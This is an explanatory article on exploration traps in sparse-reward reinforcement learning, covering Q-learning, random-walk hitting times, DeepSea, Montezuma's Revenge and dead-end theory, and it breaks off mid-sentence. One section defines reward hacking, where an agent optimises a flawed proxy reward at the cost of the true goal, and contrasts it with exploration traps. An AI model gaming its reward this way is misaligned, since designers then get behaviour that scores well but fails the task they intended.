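# Exploration traps in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: dead-end regions, risky regions and slow backward propagation of reward

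## How a reward-learning agent explores, and what an exploration trap is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to refine large language models after their initial training on text.

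In many tasks reward is rare. A robot that has to open a locked door gets no reward for the hundreds of movements before the door opens. With no reward to learn from at first, an agent in such a task acts almost at random, and what it finds first can shape its behavior for a long time. An exploration trap is a region of the environment that an agent comes to prefer because of how it explored and learned, although it could reach a better one. The term has no single origin, and researchers have studied parts of the phenomenon under other names, including dead ends, local optima and "boring areas". *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes systematic exploration under rare reward as poorly understood.

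### States, actions and Q-values

The environment is always in some state; in a maze, the state is the cell where the agent stands. The agent picks one of the available actions, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$, which may be zero or negative. An episode is a run from the starting state to a terminal state, where the run stops. The agent then starts again and keeps what it has learned. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose an action in each state. The uniform random policy picks every available action with equal probability.

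Late rewards usually count for less than early ones. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so the total that the agent tries to maximise, the return, is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives with the tenth action adds $0.99^9$, or about 0.91.

The Q-value of an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

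A beginner has to estimate those numbers. In Q-learning, the method that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed, the agent keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after every move it corrects a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action estimated to be best in $s'$.

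Suppose every entry is zero, $\alpha = 0.5$, and a move ends the episode with a reward of 0.2. The entry for that move rises to 0.1. The entry for the move before it stays at zero, because the table still held only zeros for what came next when the agent updated it. On the next pass, the earlier entry rises to $0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.1$, or about 0.05. The reward takes one more pass to reach each earlier move, which is a serious delay when the reward is fifty moves away rather than two.

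Watkins and Dayan take the initial estimates as given, and zero is a common choice. An agent that uses a neural network instead of a table can reach estimates near zero through training alone. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the network starts with small random outputs, but as long as every reward is zero, training pushes all its estimates towards zero, so even a useful new state receives a value of zero.

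The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions while it learns. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks uniformly at random among all the actions. With three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $0.9 + 0.1/3$, about 93 per cent, and each of the others with probability about 3 per cent. When several actions tie for the highest estimate, the agent chooses among them at random. An agent whose table is all zeros therefore follows the uniform random policy, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

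### Sparse reward

Reward is sparse when it is zero on nearly all steps and non-zero at only a few states. In *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) call an environment sparse when the uniform random policy has almost no chance of finding a reward. This is usually because the reward is far away, but a nearby reward that exists for only a few time steps has the same effect.

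*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) uses a milder version, in which the only reward is at a goal that the agent occasionally reaches through random actions or a lucky starting position. If random actions never find a reward, the agent has no false preference and just wanders. The traps defined above therefore require at least one reward that the agent can find by chance, so that which reward it finds can matter.

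Before the agent finds its first reward, it cannot tell the two cases apart. Every action has brought zero reward, so the expected return is flat and gives the agent no direction in which to improve. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point out that epsilon-greedy and other simple exploration rules then choose uniformly at random among the actions. Their usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which DQN never scored above zero. DQN, a 2015 system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, did well on many other Atari games.

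*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyzes a constructed example with zero initial values and reward only at the goal. No estimate changes until the agent first reaches the goal, and the amount of experience an epsilon-greedy agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The paper then changes the reward without changing the best policy or the zero initial values, and the experience needed grows only polynomially. Zero is an optimistic estimate under the new reward, so the agent tries an action, finds it worse than estimated, and moves on to another. Zero initial values therefore encourage exploration when most outcomes are worse than estimated, and discourage it when outcomes can only be better.

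### Three doors

In this example, an agent starts every episode in a hall with three doors. Choosing a door takes one move. The discount factor is 0.99 and all estimates begin at zero.

Door A opens onto a passage where the agent can only move forward. After 5 moves, the episode ends with a reward of +0.2.

Door B opens onto a ledge of 4 cells. In each cell, one action moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall, which ends the episode with a reward of −1. Advancing from the last cell earns +1 and also ends the episode.

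Door C opens onto a long corridor with a reward of +1 ten cells ahead. The agent can step forward or back, and the corridor also extends behind the entrance, so the agent must make up every backward step with an extra forward one. If it doesn't reach the reward within 30 moves, the episode ends and it gets no reward.

| Door | Moves to the reward, counting the door | Value with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
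| A | 6 | $0.99^5 \times 0.2 \approx 0.19$ |
| B | 5 | $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$ |
| C | 11 | $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ |

The exponent is one less than the number of moves because the reward for the first move is not discounted. A perfect player would choose Door B. It would lose about 0.06 by taking Door C instead, and about four fifths of the available value by taking Door A.

The passage behind Door A is a dead end, roughly as *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) uses the term, because once inside, the agent reaches an inferior ending whatever it does. The ledge is a risky region, with a good way through but harm at every wrong step. Its 0.96 assumes that the agent never slips, so it will matter whether a learning method counts the agent's own random steps, as on-policy methods do, or leaves them out, as off-policy methods such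 as Q-learning do. The only difficulty with the corridor behind Door C is its length.

### The argument in premises

Why should an agent that updates its estimates correctly end up at Door A? The argument has three premises.

**1. Random action visits regions very unevenly.** The uniform random policy opens each door in the hall equally often, but it reaches the rewards behind them at very different rates. Every entry through Door A ends at the +0.2 reward. Crossing the ledge takes four correct choices in a row, so random play succeeds about once in sixteen attempts. In the corridor, the agent must take ten more steps forward than backward within thirty steps, with each direction equally likely. The layout alone determines how much of the early experience contains a reward, and which one.

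**2. Value reaches the start only through repeated visits along the path.** *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives the cleanest statement, for an idealised procedure that knows the environment and updates every state at once in each sweep. With zero initial values and a single reward $R$ at the goal, a state $d$ moves away has, after $k$ sweeps, the value

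$$V_k(s) = \gamma^{d-1} R \ \text{ if } d \le k, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Each sweep extends the correct values one step outwards, and the entries beyond them are still blank. A learning agent does worse than this procedure because it corrects only the entries for moves it makes. With a learning rate of 1, its first trip through Door A corrects the estimate for the last move of the passage, its second corrects the estimate for the move before that, and only its sixth gives the door itself a positive value. Door B needs at least five visits, including one complete crossing, and a fall can use up a visit without bringing the value any closer to the hall. Door A will often get a positive value first, but not always.

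*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measured separately whether an agent finds a reward and whether it learns to seek it. The agent was tested in DeepSea, a grid where it must choose correctly at every step of a descent to reach the reward. At depth 12, A2C, a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together, found the reward in all 15 runs and reached it in 89 per cent of episodes in the last stretch of training. At depth 14 it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero. The experiment shows that an agent can find a reward once, or even several times, with no lasting effect on its behaviour. It does not isolate slow backward propagation of value as the cause, and A2C is not Q-learning.

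**3. The agent favors the option with the highest current estimate, so its later visits concentrate there.** Once Door A has a positive estimate and the other two doors are still at zero, an epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes Door A in about 93 episodes out of 100. Doors B and C drop from one episode in three to one in thirty each. The corridor was already hard to get through, and the agent now enters it a tenth as often. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it never enters again. This effect is lock-in, in which an early preference cuts off the experience that would correct it.

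The agent therefore comes to prefer the region whose reward first propagates back to the starting state, even if that region is a dead end or dangerous.

This conclusion describes a tendency, and it has two limits. First, the reward the agent finds first may be the best one. If the +1 lay behind Door A and the +0.2 at the end of the corridor, the same three steps would lead the agent quickly to the best region, which would count as efficient learning. Second, the agent's preference may not be permanent. As long as $\varepsilon$ stays above zero, the agent keeps sampling the other doors, and whether it samples them enough before training stops depends on the values in the particular problem.

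A small simulation in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the mechanism with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal. The simulation ran Q-learners with a learning rate of 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A non-zero $\varepsilon$ could raise the chance that an agent discovered the high-reward goal when it might otherwise have stayed with the low-reward one. The effect is less robust at lower learning rates, according to the paper, because agents that learn more slowly explore more before they settle. Their value estimates rise more slowly, so they keep looking elsewhere for longer.

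### Reward hacking, local optima and the trap

An agent that collects +0.2 forever while +1 is available looks, from outside, much like an agent with a badly designed reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the second failure, reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It requires two reward functions, the true one and an imperfect proxy on which the agent trains, and it occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) shortens this to doing well by the proxy and badly by the true reward.

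The three-door world has only one reward function, and the agent at Door A earns 0.19 under it when 0.96 was possible. If the designer had typed +2 by mistake instead of +0.2, Door A would be the right choice under the reward as written, and an agent that took it would be reward hacking. The designer must correct the reward function to fix reward hacking, but can fix an exploration trap by changing only how the agent gathers experience.

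An experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) comes close to separating the two. In the task MysteryPath, the agent must find and remember an invisible path. The experimenters added a small penalty for each step off the path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty does not change the best policy. Yet success fell to 0.00 with every network design tested. The typical agent did not fall once in the last 80 per cent of training. It moved quite randomly among cells it had already found to be safe until the episode ran out of time. This behaviour scored poorly on the reward used in training, so it was not reward hacking.

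Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states brought two of the network designs back to the success rates of 0.55 to 0.60 that they had reached without the penalty. One bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and the other only 0.3 times, yet one of the designs recovered equally well with either, so it seems unlikely that the bonuses worked simply by outweighing the penalty. The same penalty did not lower success in this way in a second task, MemoryS13, which had no penalty-free place for the agent to settle.

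A trap is harder to distinguish from an ordinary local optimum, and the literature does not always make the distinction. The neuroscience introduction calls staying with the low-reward goal "locally optimal". *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings* defines a class of "exploration-adverse" tasks, in which every action is penalized and only the goal gives a reward, and notes that doing nothing is always a local optimum in these tasks.

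A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves. It is a property of the objective, so someone with complete knowledge of the environment could identify it before any agent had taken a step. An exploration trap arises from the agent's learning history. The agent does not visit the better region, so its estimates for that region are missing or out of date. Q-learning with a table illustrates the difference. Watkins and Dayan proved that, with suitable learning rates, its estimates approach the correct values from any starting point, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If such an agent keeps choosing Door A, it is in an exploration trap rather than at a local optimum. Its table holds zeros for Doors B and C instead of the correct values, 0.96 and 0.90, and enough visits to those doors would correct them.

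With methods that adjust the policy directly, in small steps towards higher expected return, an agent can be at a local optimum and in an exploration trap at the same time. An agent that always chooses Door A and would still act at random on the ledge is one example. Shifting a little probability from Door A to Door B lowers its expected return, even when that return is calculated exactly, because random steps on the ledge mostly end in a fall. The MysteryPath agents were probably in the same position.

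We can test for an exploration trap by giving the agent plenty of experience of every region, including the successful routes, without changing the reward or the learning method. If the agent then stops preferring the poorer region, it was, by definition, in an exploration trap. If it still prefers that region, the fault lies in the reward or the learning method.

The most similar trap in the literature is the "Boring Areas Trap" described in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which is caused by noisy rewards. When rewards are steady in some regions and erratic in others, an agent that underrates an erratic region moves to a steady one. It would leave only if it came to underrate the steady region too, but this rarely happens because it now samples only that region, where rewards vary little. According to the paper, random initial values alone trap about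 half of all agents this way early in training. The regions differ in the variance of their rewards rather than in how distant the rewards are, but the agent gets stuck in the same way.

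## Where random actions take an agent

The first premise is that random actions take an agent to some regions far more often than others. This can happen even when every action is equally likely, because where the agent is after fifty moves depends on how the moves connect the states. In several of the examples below, an agent has to advance ten cells, and the average time it takes ranges from about 100 moves to more than 1,000 episodes.

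### Visits follow links

Picture a maze as a graph, with a node for each cell and a link between two cells if the agent can step from either one to the other. The uniform random policy picks one of the links at the current node, each with the same probability, and mathematicians call the resulting path a random walk. If the graph is connected and the walk never stops, the share of time it spends at a node $v$ settles at

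$$\pi(v) = \frac{d(v)}{2E}$$

where $d(v)$ is the number of links at $v$ and $E$ is the number of links in the whole graph. To see why, suppose the shares already have these values. Each node divides its share equally among its links, so every link carries traffic of $1/2E$ in each direction. Every node then receives exactly as much as it sends out, and the shares stay as they are. A junction with six links therefore gets three times as many visits as a corridor cell with two, and six times as many as the last cell of a blind alley.

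One-way moves upset this balance. Catacora Ocana and colleagues call an environment reversible if an agent that can get from A to B can also get from B to A. Their examples of irreversible moves include a game character falling off a cliff it cannot climb and a robot arm throwing an object out of reach. Suppose a region has entrances but no exit, and an agent outside it has a 1 per cent chance of falling in at each step. After 500 steps, the chance that the agent is still outside is below 1 per cent, however large the outside area is. The end of an episode returns the agent to the start, which limits how long it can stay trapped but also erases any progress it had made elsewhere.

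Even without one-way moves, the shape of a graph strongly affects how long a random walk takes to reach a node. The average number of steps the walk takes to first reach a node is called that node's hitting time. Suppose the link from node $u$ to node $v$ is the only link between the two sides of the graph, and $u$'s side has $E'$ links. Nothing beyond $v$ can affect when the walk first arrives there, so we can treat $v$ as the end of the graph. Then $v$ has one of the graph's $E'+1$ links, so the walk spends a share $1/(2E'+2)$ of its time at $v$ and returns there every $2E'+2$ steps on average. The first of those steps goes from $v$ to $u$, so the trip from $u$ to $v$ takes $2E'+1$ steps on average.

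The lollipop graph is the classic bad case. It consists of a clique, a group of $k$ nodes that all have links to one another, with a tail of $t$ further nodes in a line. The clique alone has $k(k-1)/2$ links, so the first step along the tail takes $k(k-1)+1$ moves on average. Adding up the whole tail gives

$$t\,k(k-1) + t^2$$

moves from the foot of the tail to its tip. With 20 nodes in the clique and 10 in the tail, that is 3,900 moves. The same tail without the rest of the clique takes 100. The walk keeps wandering back into the clique, where nineteen of the twenty links at the foot of the tail lead. When the clique holds two thirds of the $n$ nodes, the time is about $4n^3/27$, and no undirected graph has hitting times that grow faster than the cube of its size.

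*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) builds on an earlier result about the covering length. This is the number of steps within which an agent has at least an even chance of trying every action in every state. If the covering length grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of states, then Q-learning finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. A cubic bound meets this condition, so random exploration is enough in a world whose links all work both ways. This guarantee may be of limited practical use, because the number of states in a video game or a robot's workspace can be extremely large.

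### Exponential and quadratic discovery

Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions $L$ times in a row to reach the reward, and a wrong choice ends the episode. An agent acting at random succeeds with probability $2^{-L}$, so its first success takes $2^L$ episodes on average. That is 1,024 episodes for ten steps and about a million for twenty. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, derive the same figure for a chain of $N$ states, which requires $N-1$ correct choices. The agent fails $2^{N-1}-1$ times on average before it first sees the reward. The effect is similar if a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, in which case ten correct choices in a row take 2,046 moves on average.

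A corridor where a wrong move costs only one cell is a different matter. Let $h_i$ be the average number of moves an agent needs to get from cell $i$ to cell $i+1$ for the first time, with a wall behind cell 0, so that a backward move there leaves the agent in place. At cell 0 half of all moves fail, so $h_0 = 2$. Further along, half of all moves lose a cell that the agent then has to win back:

$$h_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{i-1} + h_i), \quad \text{so} \quad h_i = h_{i-1} + 2.$$

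The total over $L$ cells is $L(L+1)$, or 110 moves for ten cells. Discovery time grows with the square of the distance.

That result holds only if forward and backward moves are equally likely. If the agent has three actions, one forward and two backward, the recurrence becomes $h_i = 2h_{i-1} + 3$, so $h_i$ roughly doubles at every cell. The agent can still undo any move, but the cubic bound doesn't apply because it assumes that equal numbers of actions lead forward and backward across each boundary.

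| Cells to advance | Equal chances forward and back (moves) | Two backward actions, one forward (moves) | Wrong action ends the episode (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 6,108 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 420 | 6.3 million | 1.05 million |
| 50 | 2,550 | $6.8 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

Even quadratic growth makes exploration slow. After $t$ moves, a balanced random walk is typically about $\sqrt{t}$ cells from its start, so getting 100 cells away takes about 10,000 moves. In *Subwords as Skills*, Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023) mapped where agents went in AntMaze, a simulated maze that a four-legged robot must cross to earn its only reward. One agent, SAC-discrete, receives a bonus for keeping its actions random. Over the first million training steps, averaged across five runs, its visits clustered so tightly around the start that the dot marking the start position hid most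 of them. Yunis and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which, without any reward, pushes the agent to weight all actions evenly and so produces Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. However, the robot's actions move its joints, and random joint movements probably carry it even less far than random steps would.

In *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Whitehead (1991) studied "unbiased" Q-learning, whose initial values, such as all zeros, favour no action. He found that its search time can be exponential in the depth of the state space, which is roughly the distance to the goal. If the learner could get feedback from an outside critic or watch another agent, the time was at most linear in the number of states. Whitehead warns that the analysis covers only a restricted class of tasks. His companion paper, *Complexity and Cooperation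 in Q-Learning* (1991), identifies this class as homogeneous state spaces, which he chose because they are tractable to analyse. The result therefore does not establish that zero-initialised Q-learning usually takes exponential time.

The exponential figures apply to an agent that learns nothing from its failures. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that a simple change to the task's representation or to the initial values makes such problems tractable. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* describes the two options, which are to penalise the agent for every action or to start its estimates at different values. Either change makes the starting estimates optimistic, so the agent tries new actions instead of walking at random.

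### The three doors under random play

The three-door world contains both kinds of path. As worked out earlier, the chance of reaching the reward is 1 behind Door A and 1/16 behind Door B.

The corridor behind Door C takes a little more work. The agent has to get ten cells ahead of the entrance at some point within 30 steps. Let $S$ be its position after 30 steps if it kept walking past the reward. Every walk that touches cell 10 and ends beyond it has a mirror image, equally likely, that touches cell 10 and ends short of it. The chance of reaching the reward is therefore

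$$P(S \ge 10) + P(S > 10) \approx 0.049 + 0.021 \approx 0.07.$$

A wall directly behind the entrance would raise this to about 0.11, because moving backward into the wall would use up a step but leave the agent where it was.

| Door | Chance of the reward per entry | Chance per episode | Average episodes to the first find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| B | 0.063 | 0.021 | 48 |
| C | 0.071 | 0.024 | 42 |

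The corridor is more than twice as long as the ledge, yet a random agent is slightly more likely to get through it, because the agent can recover from mistakes there. Door A is far more likely than either to lead the agent to a reward. An agent that plays at random until it finds a positive reward will find the +0.2 first about 88 per cent of the time.

A Q-learner does better than random play on the ledge, for the reason Koenig and Simmons identified. A fall gives a reward of −1, so the estimate for that action drops below zero and the agent prefers the other action the next time it reaches that cell. Apart from occasional epsilon-greedy slips, it falls at most once in each cell, and on average it first gets across on its third or fourth entry, compared with the sixteenth for random play. If a fall gave a reward of zero, the estimates would stay at zero and the agent would learn nothing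 from falling.

The faster crossing barely changes which reward the agent finds first. It still finds the +0.2 first in about 84 per cent of runs, because Door A gives its reward on the first entry. But the agent may find a +1 before the small reward has propagated back to the hall, so finding the +0.2 first does not determine which door it ends up preferring.

### The chain and DeepSea

Researchers have built small environments to measure this kind of difficulty. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a chain of $N$ states in which the agent starts in $s_2$, next to the end state $s_1$, and each episode lasts $N+9$ steps. The reward is 1/1000 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_N$, at the far end (Tang and Agrawal, 2018, *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). Once the agent enters either end state it stays there, so $s_1$ is a dead end with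 a small reward, much like Door A.

Tang and Agrawal give the expected time for a random agent to reach the far end as $2^{N-2}$ steps, but this is the average number of episodes the agent would need to get there without stepping back. The time limit allows up to five backward steps, so for $N = 20$ a random agent reaches the far end about once in 2,300 episodes rather than once in 262,144. It reaches the near end in about 86 per cent of episodes, so it gets the small reward about 1,900 times as often as the large one. For $N = 50$, it reaches the far end about once in 58 billion episodes.

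The time limit causes most of this. Without it, the agent would reach the far end before the near one with probability $1/(N-1)$, which is one episode in 19 for the shorter chain and one in 49 for the longer. A limit that gives plenty of time to an agent that already knows the route can be so short that random actions almost never reach the far end.

Learning agents often spend little time acting at random. In a later comparison on the same chain, *Provable and Practical* (2023) used a DQN baseline whose $\varepsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 1,000 steps. On a chain of 20 states, those steps make up about 34 episodes. Even if every move were random, the agent would have less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching the large reward in that time.

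The chain is a flawed test because the correct action is the same in every state. Moerland and colleagues ran epsilon-greedy agents with neural networks on two versions of their own chain, in which a wrong action ends the episode. When they drew the correct action at random for each state, the agents learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. When "right" was always correct, the agents solved the task, although a calculation based on uniform random actions would rule that out for long chains. Moerland and colleagues attribute this to the network's tendency to generalise, which can easily lead it to favour the same action in every state, as the optimal policy does. A uniform random policy is therefore only an approximation of how an untrained network behaves, and sometimes a poor one.

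DeepSea, the grid in the earlier A2C experiment, closes this loophole. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an $N$ by $N$ grid. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, either to the left or to the right. The action that moves it right differs from cell to cell, so repeating one action doesn't keep the agent moving in one direction. A chest at the bottom right holds a treasure worth 1 or, in some versions, a bomb worth −1. To open it, the agent must go right at all $N$ steps, which happens with probability $2^{-N}$ if it acts randomly. Each step right along the diagonal also incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$, so the full route to the treasure earns 0.99.

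At $N = 50$, a random agent needs about $10^{15}$ episodes to open the chest. According to Osband and colleagues, an agent that explores in a directed way, remembering which action leads right and taking it whenever it knows, opens the chest within 50 episodes. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from acting at random rather than from the grid itself.

DeepSea's small penalty for going right makes the task harder for an ordinary learner, which discovers the penalty long before the treasure and then prefers to go left. The penalty on the ledge had the opposite effect because it discouraged the wrong action. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2024 comparison that fits this, in which DQN and A2C each played 10,000 episodes at $N = 10$ without a success. A uniform random player would average about ten successes in that many episodes, and its chance of having none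 is about 6 in 100,000. Both agents therefore appear to have done worse than chance, though the comparison gives no spread between runs and is weak evidence on its own.

DeepSea has since become a standard test. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes it at 21 sizes from 10 to 50 and scores agents after 10,000 episodes. A random player finds the treasure within that many episodes on average only at the two smallest sizes, 10 and 12. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a close relative that also penalizes moving right and scrambles the actions, partly to keep methods that search directly over policies from solving it easily. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) also uses DeepSea. At $N = 20$, where random play needs about a million episodes, its directed method first found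 the treasure after about 400 on average.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

Researchers designed these artificial environments to defeat random exploration. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a commercial game that happened to do the same. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that DQN failed to score in it throughout 50 million frames of training.

Much of this is due to the first room. The character has to fetch a key, return to where it started and leave through one of two locked doors. On the way it must walk towards a moving skull and jump over it, and a slight mistake loses a life. The room combines the long route of the corridor with the danger of the ledge.

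Moerland and colleagues ran 50,000 episodes of random play, each up to 500 steps long, in each of several environments and recorded the distribution of returns. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly all episodes had the same return, as in the chain. They propose the entropy of this distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, as a rough gauge of difficulty. The lower the entropy, the less information the returns give an agent. But they point out that a small, easy reward spreads the returns out and makes a task look easier than it is, which matters for exploration traps. By this gauge, adding Door A to a world that had only Doors B and C would seem to make the task easier.

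How an episode ends can also change where an agent goes. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an agent that earned bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. With the usual six lives, it learned to die right after taking the key, because the game then put the character back at the start with the key still in hand. It then discovered about 15 rooms per run. With a single life, it had to walk back through places it already knew, and it never left the first room.

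Scores rose substantially after DQN. By April 2023, when Catacora Ocana and colleagues published their survey, the best general-purpose agents scored about 11,000 points, more than twice an amateur's score and roughly enough to finish the first level. Go-Explore, a more specialised method, had reached about 40,000 without prior knowledge of the game. The human record was 1.3 million. None of these gains came from plain random exploration, which is still unsuited to the game.

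Random exploration works better in most Atari games. Osband and colleagues tested their exploration method on 49 of them and found that its peak scores were roughly similar to those of epsilon-greedy DQN, though their method learned faster. They suggest that random exploration may work so well in many of these games because small rewards always lie along the best path. They add that a randomly exploring agent would have no hope in a game that gave a small immediate reward for dying.

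## Dead-end regions

In many video games, a character that steps off a platform falls for a while before losing a life, and no button the player presses on the way down makes any difference. Random actions often lead an agent into dead ends like this, where it learns little. In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues developed a theory of exploration based on these dead ends, along with a method for avoiding them.

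### What counts as a dead end

Fatemi and colleagues call a terminal state undesired if it prevents the agent from achieving the maximum return. A state is a dead end if every trajectory from it, meaning every possible sequence of later states and actions, reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1 after a finite number of steps. That number can be random, so the agent may continue for three steps or three hundred. They call such a trajectory a dead-end trajectory, and every state along it is also a dead end.

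In another summary of the same work, Fatemi and colleagues use a stricter wording, that an agent in a dead end cannot collect any positive reward. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the method, uses both wordings, but its formal definition is the strict one. A state is a dead end if no move into it earns a positive reward, no trajectory from it contains one, and every trajectory from it reaches an undesired terminal state within a bounded number of steps.

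Once the agent has entered the passage behind Door A, it can get at most +0.2. The passage is a dead end under the looser wording, because the agent can no longer get the maximum return, but not under the strict wording, because +0.2 is a positive reward.

Read literally, the looser definition also makes the whole corridor behind Door C a dead end. With the discount factor of 0.99, perfect play is worth 0.90 through Door C and 0.96 through Door B, a loss of 0.06. To apply the definition sensibly, someone has to decide how large a loss matters. The strict definition avoids that decision but leaves out Door A, where the agent is most likely to get trapped.

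Whether a blind alley in a maze is a dead end depends on what the state includes. Suppose the agent is at the end of an alley 20 cells deep and the episode will stop in 15 moves. If the state is just the agent's cell, it is not a dead end, because some trajectories from that cell lead out of the alley. If the state also includes the number of moves left, it is a dead end under both wordings, provided that running out of time counts as an undesired ending.

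The corridor behind Door C contains dead ends of this kind. The agent has 30 moves to get ten cells ahead, so it can take up to ten backward steps and still reach the reward. After an eleventh, it cannot reach the reward in time, even if every remaining move is forward. An agent that observes only its position cannot tell that it has passed this point.

### Why a dead end can look harmless

An agent usually gets no warning when it enters a dead end. It receives the same zero reward as almost everywhere else, and it still has actions to choose from. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the environment signals an undesired terminal state when the agent reaches it, but not that it signals a dead end, which may begin far earlier.

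Any penalty comes at the end of the dead-end trajectory and propagates back through the value estimates only one step at a time. Discounting also shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 counts for about −0.37 when it is 100 steps away and about −0.05 when it is 300 steps away. The penalty therefore barely lowers the estimated value of entering a long dead end.

A dead end in the looser sense can even look attractive, because the agent cannot learn that the +0.2 behind Door A is a poor result until it finds one of the +1 rewards.

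The alternatives can also look worse than they are. Uber, whose researchers developed Go-Explore, gives the example of the Atari game *Pitfall*. Many actions there bring small negative rewards, such as the penalty for touching an enemy, so most learning methods produce an agent that stands still and never collects the treasures. Standing still becomes a dead end only when too little time remains to reach any treasure, because until then the agent could still start moving.

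### The bridge effect

Dead ends are most costly when they are common and the reward is far away. Fatemi and colleagues call this combination the bridge effect, after a narrow bridge where most steps lead over the edge. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri turn it into a test on the uniform random policy. An environment has a bridge effect if, for every number of steps $N$ greater than 1,

$$P(\text{positive reward within } N \text{ steps}) < P(\text{dead end within } N \text{ steps}).$$

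Elsewhere, the application compares dead ends with undesired terminal states instead of with rewards. That comparison would tell us little, since an agent must enter a dead end before it can reach the terminal state that follows.

The ledge behind Door B passes the test if we count a fall as a dead end. A random agent has fallen with probability 1/2 after one move along the ledge, 3/4 after two and 15/16 after four. Its chance of a reward is zero until the fourth move and 1/16 from then on.

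Under the strict definition, the three-door world as a whole has no bridge effect. Within six moves of the start, a random agent has fallen from the ledge with probability 15/48, or 31 per cent. By then it has also had time to reach the +0.2 behind Door A, which raises its chance of a positive reward to 17/48, or 35 per cent. Adding an easy small reward therefore removes the bridge effect without making the ledge any easier to cross. Moerland and colleagues' entropy gauge has the same weakness.

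### Secure exploration

The method that Fatemi and colleagues propose reduces the chance of an action according to how likely it is to lead to a dead end. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, let $S_D$ be the set of dead ends, and let $\eta$ be the policy the agent uses to explore. The policy is secure if, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{s' \in S_D} T(s,a,s') \ge 1-\lambda \quad \text{implies} \quad \eta(s,a) \le \lambda.$$

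If an action leads to a dead end 80 per cent of the time, the agent can choose it at most 20 per cent of the time, and it cannot choose an action that always leads to one.

This restriction does not stop Q-learning from finding the best policy. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give a theorem that its estimates still converge to the optimal values if there are finitely many states and actions, all estimates start at zero, the learning rates meet the standard conditions, and the agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end. Because the estimates start at zero, those for a dead-end region may stay there if the agent stops visiting it, but under the strict definition the region's true value is at most zero.

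The agent cannot apply the condition directly, because it knows neither the probabilities nor which states are dead ends. It therefore learns a second table of values, $q_e$, alongside its ordinary Q-values. The states and moves are the same, but the rewards are different. The agent records −1 when it enters an undesired terminal state and 0 for every other move, and it applies no discount. After each move it updates the second table with

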